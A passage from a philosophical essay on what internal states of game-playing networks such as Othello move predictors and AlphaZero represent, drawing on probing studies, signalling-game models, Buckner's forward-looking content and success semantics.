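If useful distinctions fix what an agent represents, a network trained on a task should represent situations alike when the task doesn't require telling them apart. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks trained to predict the next move in Othello. Rather than probe the activations, they taught a trained network a small new task and observed how it generalised, reasoning that its generalisations reveal which inputs it treats as similar.

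In each of 100 tasks, the researchers gave every board a new random label, 0 or 1. They trained the network on 100 lists of moves, each paired with the label of the resulting board, and then collected its predictions for other lists. If a network relies on the board, its labels for two lists should always match when the lists lead to the same board, and match only by chance when they lead to different boards. All the test lists came from ten-move openings that reach a single common board by different orders of moves, so that a network couldn't succeed just by recognising reordered lists.

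The researchers suspected that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. In a simpler task from the same study, an agent stands on a line of five places and can step left, step right or stay. At either end, one step is illegal. Places 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves could merge them without making its next prediction worse.

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that have the same legal moves with pairs that have different legal moves. A score of 1 means the network separates the boards perfectly, and 0 means its predictions are uninformative.

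| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five designs separated boards less well when the boards had the same legal moves, and each gap was statistically significant. Training also made the transformer merge more boards overall. It scored 0.624 at telling boards apart, while a transformer that started the new tasks from random parameters scored 0.843. The two were about equally consistent when different lists led to the same board (0.703 and 0.708).

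The researchers also trained a network to write out the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one, so the network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

These results fit the view that a network's distinctions follow its task, which here depended on legal moves. But the networks do not treat boards with the same legal moves as identical, since the scores in the middle column are well above 0. The original training also helped the transformer learn properties that legal moves don't settle. After further training on whether there were more black or white discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the original training.

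The Othello probes suggest the same thing, since they could read nearly every square. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* also reports up to 99% accuracy in matching seven models' internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across the models. A network can encode the full board and still rely on a coarser grouping when it generalises from a few examples.

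The evidence therefore counts against the strict claim that an agent has *only* the distinctions that help it, because networks keep extra information. A defender can say that information a network never uses isn't part of its vocabulary, but the Othello networks seem to use the board to some extent, since changing their encoding of it changes their predictions.

These networks, like Othello-GPT, were trained to predict moves, not to win, so they could treat boards that called for the same prediction as the same without hurting their performance, even if one board was winning and the other lost. The same experiment on a self-taught chess network would be more informative. Researchers could give random labels to positions and see whether the network generalises across positions with the same best move, similar values, or a shared human label such as an unsafe king.

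### Allied accounts of categories and content

Philosophers who study signalling games reach a similar conclusion about living things. In these games, one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and another player sees only the signal and chooses an act. In a *sim-max game*, the states are arranged by similarity, and the players get a partial reward if the act is nearly right. Over many rounds of evolution or learning, the players settle on signals that each cover a range of states, which is a simple model of how categories arise.

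O'Connor (2016), in *Games and Kinds*, uses such models to argue against the view that words will track clusters of properties in the world. Suppose most chess positions have either one or two enemy pieces near the king, or five or six, and that a defensive move is worth making only when there are six. Positions with five and six look similar, but players who did well would learn to separate them because they call for different moves. This is a reason to doubt Martínez's suggestion that an agent's state represents a natural cluster of properties. The cluster explains why the properties go together, but success may depend on a distinction within it.

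The models also show that usefulness may not determine where a boundary goes. Suppose there are five states in a row, two signals, and a payoff that falls by one for each step between the act and the state. If one signal covers states 1 and 2 and the other covers 3 to 5, the best acts are off by three steps in total. The total is the same if the signals cover 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. Both arrangements are optimal, and chance determines which one the players reach. O'Connor calls such terms conventional even when they fit the structure of the world. Two training runs of AlphaZero could likewise produce networks that place the boundary of "unsafe king" differently and play equally well.

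In *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, O'Connor argues that organisms evolve to group together states in which similar actions lead to similar results. On this view, categories neither copy the world's own divisions nor are invented arbitrarily. State abstractions in reinforcement learning give a more precise version of this idea, with expected values in place of evolutionary payoffs.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, looks at how an agent improves, whereas older theories look back to what a state indicated when evolution or learning gave it control over behaviour. Buckner argues that the philosopher Fred Dretske's version of the older approach faces a dilemma. If a state has to match its content perfectly during learning, learners have almost no room to make mistakes. If it only has to match fairly well, it matches many things at once, as the frog's state matches both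 specks and insects.

Buckner proposes that a state's content is whatever the learner's own correction of errors tends to make it track better over time. If a bird that has snapped at inedible specks learns to leave them alone, the state that made it snap was about prey even when the specks fooled it. The same test could be applied to AlphaZero's training. Suppose a pattern in the activations became a steadily better indicator of forced checkmates from one saved copy of the network to the next, while its match with the number of enemy pieces near the king got worse. The pattern would then be about the checkmates. The what–when–where plots that McGrath and colleagues drew for AlphaZero provide nearly the right data, but each point comes from a new probe, so the plots don't follow one fixed pattern over time.

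Buckner's account fits AlphaZero imperfectly. He grounds content in the agent's own ability to detect its errors, and he has in mind whole animals that explore their surroundings and compare what they expect with what they perceive. AlphaZero's training does compare its predictions with results, but a separate algorithm makes the comparison, and it stops when training ends. Buckner also suggests that content comes in tiers, from states shaped by evolution, through simple associative learning, to learning from prediction errors and perhaps language. A trained network that no longer learns is hard to place on that scale. One could count the network and its training algorithm together as the agent, but then the finished program that plays the games is only part of that agent.

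Patrick Butlin's "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021) also ties what a system can represent to the tasks it performs. Butlin argues that a language model that performs only linguistic tasks can't represent the concrete things that human words describe, whereas a chatbot may perform tasks that concern the world beyond the text. Such a chatbot could then share our concepts through language, much as people who can't recognise an elm can still have the concept because their community includes experts. AlphaZero performs a task in chess, so by Butlin's argument it could represent features of chess. It uses no language, so if it has the concept of king safety, it must have acquired it through its own play.

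### Properties that never come apart in play

If an agent never meets a position where only one of two properties is present, we can't use the usefulness of a distinction to determine which property the agent's concept is about. Whether this is a problem depends on why the properties occur together. If the rules of chess make them true in exactly the same legal positions, the choice between them is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

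Unlike a record of past correlations, success semantics can determine which of two properties a state represents even if the two always occurred together in the agent's games, as long as some legal position separates them. Suppose a state leads an agent to defend its king, and in every game so far enemy pieces near the king have meant a real mating threat. A researcher now sets up a position with the pieces nearby but no threat, and the agent wastes a move defending. Defending succeeds only when there is a threat, so the state represents the threat and is mistaken in the new position.

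This answer is attractive because it leaves room for error, but it relies on a fact that never affected the agent, since no training game penalised it for responding to harmless pieces. Someone who thinks a state's content should explain how it came to work as it does may prefer "enemy pieces near the king", which is what the state responds to. The open-file example raises the same problem. If a rook does well because it has seven available moves, and not because the file is open, then success favours mobility as the content, even if the unit's activations follow open files exactly.

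A state could also be useful even if it is usually wrong. If defending saves 0.9 of a point when there is a mating threat and loses 0.05 when there isn't, then defending improves the expected result whenever the chance of a threat is above one in nineteen. A state could therefore cause useful defensive moves even if its supposed content, "there is a mating threat", were false nine times out of ten. It might be better to say that the state means there could be a threat, which would make it true much more often.

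*Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) raises a similar worry. In its example, Ida is only half sure that a claim is true, and she accepts a bet that pays her $500 if the claim is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action succeeds if the claim is false, so the theory seems to give her belief the opposite of its real content. AlphaZero's states are all graded, and its moves often work like bets. One reply is to say that a state's content depends on what the agent would do if the state were at full strength. Researchers could test this on a network by raising the relevant activations, but only within the range that real positions produce.

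### Best moves or values

In the four-position example, grouping positions by best move gave different groups from grouping them by move values. A critic can say that we choose between these groupings, so the agent's concepts are still not settled. Part of the answer is that the choice of grouping affects how well an agent can plan. According to Walsh and colleagues, an agent that plans with any of the stricter groupings will find a plan that is also best in the original problem. Planning with the best-move grouping can lead to a worse plan.

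To see why, suppose a player can choose between a move that leads to $s_1$ and one that leads to $s_3$. Move $a$ is best in both positions, so a player who groups positions only by best move has no reason to prefer one. A random choice is worth 0.75 on average, while choosing $s_1$ is worth 0.9. An agent that looks ahead has to know how good a position is as well as what to do in it. AlphaZero's search looks ahead and uses the value output to judge how good positions are, so AlphaZero as a whole needs to separate $s_1$ from $s_3$.

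Walsh and colleagues also built a small example to compare the groupings. An agent moves around a grid, and each situation consists of the agent's column and row, a colour and a counter. The agent can also change the colour, which carries a larger penalty for some colours than for others, or advance the counter, which always carries the same penalty. Neither action helps it reach the goal.

| Grouping | What it has to keep |
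|---|---|
| Same move values | Column, row and colour |
| Same best move and value | Column and row |
| Same best move | Column |

The colour matters only for the value of a move that the agent should never make. An agent that knew only the column could in principle choose correctly everywhere, but one that planned using only the column would choose badly. The grouping by best move and value is the coarsest in their list that guarantees good planning. Learning can require a finer grouping. With the grouping by best move and value, a standard method called Q-learning may never settle on stable values unless the agent's way of choosing actions stays fixed. It does settle if the grouping preserves every move's value.

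The reply does tie the choice of grouping to the agent's design, but AlphaZero is designed to use its groupings for more than one purpose. The policy output has to match the search's whole distribution over moves, which takes finer distinctions than naming the best move. The value output has to match a single number, so it could group together positions with entirely different best moves. As with bishops and knights, a distinction may exist for one output and not the other. Perhaps an agent's concepts are relative to a part of the agent and its job. Which concepts each part has would still be a fact about the agent, but the question "does AlphaZero have this concept?" could have two answers.

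With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so $Q(s,m)$ would take only three values. Grouping by those values would lose most of the distinctions strong players care about, such as whether a drawn position is easy or hard to defend. The distinctions useful to a real agent depend on how it and its opponents play. If AlphaZero faced weaker opponents, some traps would become worth setting, and the useful groups would change without any change in its network. Anyone who argues that useful distinctions fix an agent's concepts therefore has to specify the opponents. The natural choice is AlphaZero itself, because it trained against itself.

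### States that no single move depends on

Most of a network's states are far from its output. In AlphaZero's third layer, for example, McGrath and colleagues found a pattern that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. AlphaZero never bases a move on this count alone, and the same count can support a capture in one position and a retreat in another. If a state's content comes from the success of actions, it is unclear how a state like this could have content.

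The method of simultaneous equations helps here. Suppose state $X$ leads to a queen sacrifice when it occurs with state $Y$, and to a pawn advance when it occurs with state $Z$. Each move works only if both states behind it are correct. The table gives the results of trying the moves in six positions.

| Position | $Y$ would be correct | $Z$ would be correct | Sacrifice works | Advance works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
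| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No |

$Y$ would be correct in positions 1 to 4, but the sacrifice works only in 1 and 2, so $X$ is correct in those two and not in 3 or 4. The pawn advance shows that $X$ is also correct in position 5 and not in 6. If 1, 2 and 5 are the positions with a weakened king, then "weakened king" is a good description of $X$'s content, even though neither move depends on a weakened king alone.

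The method gives no information about positions where neither $Y$ nor $Z$ would be correct, because neither move would work there whatever $X$ is about. It also assumes that researchers already know when $Y$ and $Z$ are correct. Without that knowledge, they would have to work out the contents of all the states together, and more than one complete assignment might fit the results, which is the problem Quine raised about translation. Chess at least provides a huge number of equations, since researchers can try any move in any legal position.

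A University of Alberta thesis, also titled *Success Semantics*, accepts that one should begin with whole sets of beliefs and adopts Nanay's idea that an accurate representation makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. This suggests a statistical test for a network. Researchers could measure how much a state improves play when it occurs in one set of positions and not in another, averaging over many positions and combinations of other states. The best candidate for the state's content would be the set with the greatest improvement.

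The amplification experiment by Schut and colleagues comes close to a first step. Amplifying the vector for a strategic theme could improve AlphaZero's results on that theme's puzzles, and the improvement was greatest for the vectors that had best separated held-out positions. So at least some of these vectors affect success in positions where the human label applies. A vector may still help in positions outside the theme too, in which case the label would be too narrow.

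A state can also help the network without representing anything about chess. Some patterns may only keep numbers in a convenient range or carry information from one layer to another. Removing them would ruin the network's play, but that wouldn't show that they represent anything on the board. Success semantics assigns content based on when a state helps, so it can't assign any to a state that helps equally in every position.

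### Success without desires

Whyte's definition refers to desires, since an action succeeds when it fulfils one. AlphaZero was trained to win, but it is doubtful that it wants to. The thesis *Success Semantics* also discusses the objection that the theory is circular. If beliefs get their content from the fulfilment of desires, the theory needs an account of what desires are about that doesn't appeal to beliefs.

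Game agents make this problem easier in one respect. The rules of chess determine who has won without reference to anyone's mental states, so one can replace "fulfils the agent's desire" with "improves the expected result of the game" and avoid the circle. This is also closer to Ramsey, who wrote about whether the chicken's actions were useful, not about what it desired.

The replacement creates a problem because the standard of success now comes from outside the agent. Suppose someone used AlphaZero's trained network, without changing it, in a variant of chess where the player who is checkmated wins. A state that used to lead to good defensive moves would now lead to bad ones, and its condition for success would be reversed. It seems wrong for the state's content to change when nothing in the network has. The obvious remedy is to say that training sets the standard, since it adjusted the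 network's parameters to predict the results of ordinary chess.

That remedy brings back the history that Buckner wanted to avoid, but the history may be less of a problem for AlphaZero than for animals. Nobody can recover the full record of which states helped a frog's ancestors survive. Researchers who train a network know exactly what the training signal was, and they can save copies of the network, replay its games and measure how each change affected its play.

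AlphaZero's training rewards the network for predicting game results and for matching the search's choices, not directly for making good moves. Better predictions lead to better moves because the search uses them, so what is useful for training is mostly useful for winning too. But an internal state could make the estimated result more accurate without ever changing the move, which would make it useful for training but not for winning. A defender of useful distinctions has to choose between these two standards or accept that a state can count as part of the agent's vocabulary by one and not by the other.
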